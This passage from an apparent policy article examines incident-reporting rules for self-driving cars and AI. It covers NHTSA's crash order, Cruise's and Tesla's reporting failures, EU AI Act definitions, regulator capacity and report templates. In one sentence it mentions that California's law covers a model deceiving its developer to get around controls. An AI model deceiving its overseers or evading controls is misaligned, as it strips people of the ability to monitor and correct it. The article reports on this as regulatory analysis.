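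The same order did not alert NHTSA when Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses in Austin. None of the passes involved a crash, so Waymo did not have to report them, and NHTSA learned of the problem from the news. If the order had also covered traffic violations, NHTSA might have learned of the problem sooner, but only after Waymo had noticed the violations.

Companies have also broken the order. Cruise's reports omitted that one of its taxis had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In August 2025 the agency began an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. The order required them within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. If so, a shorter legal deadline would not have made the reports arrive sooner.

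### Too few incidents, too many reports

Critics of the AI laws object first to how they define an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Act covers harm that has already happened but not near misses, such as the one that could have warned TWA. California's law does cover one type of event without actual harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. Some researchers would make companies report every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe in total, as when a hiring tool rejects a few extra women at each of a thousand employers.

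The forms can also omit people who were harmed. Sidhu and colleagues note that the questions about harm in the Commission's template for high-risk systems focus on users. A rejected job applicant never used the hiring software, so a provider could fill in the form honestly without mentioning the applicants the software harmed.

Broader definitions would produce more reports than some regulators could read. The FDA receives over two million reports about medical devices each year. If each took two hours to review, the agency would need about 2,500 full-time reviewers. Software could sort the reports. The EU code reduces their number by letting companies combine similar incidents in one report, but this can hide the scale of the harm. Australia's roughly 430,000 unlawful debts could have appeared as one incident, so each report should state how many people were affected.

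In much of Europe, there may be no authority to read the reports and act on them within seven days. Only eight of the EU's 27 countries had fully appointed their AI Act authorities by March 2026, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* (2026). DQS has a commercial interest because it sells certification services, but the EU also gave delays in appointing authorities as one of its reasons for the Omnibus.

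Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules that rely on providers' disclosures work poorly when several companies share responsibility for what an AI agent does, and that occasional checks by regulators are inadequate for systems that act continuously. In the Medicare intrusion, evidence was also divided between OpenAI, which had the logs, and Australia, which had the portal.

Better reporting forms would help and would take little work to produce. The Commission's draft template already asks for the dates when an incident started, was detected and ended. Sidhu and colleagues found that the template does not define these dates, so the "end" could mean the day the provider fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If the Commission defined the three dates and published the typical gaps between them, regulators would know for the first time how long detection and correction usually take,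 at least for the incidents that companies report.
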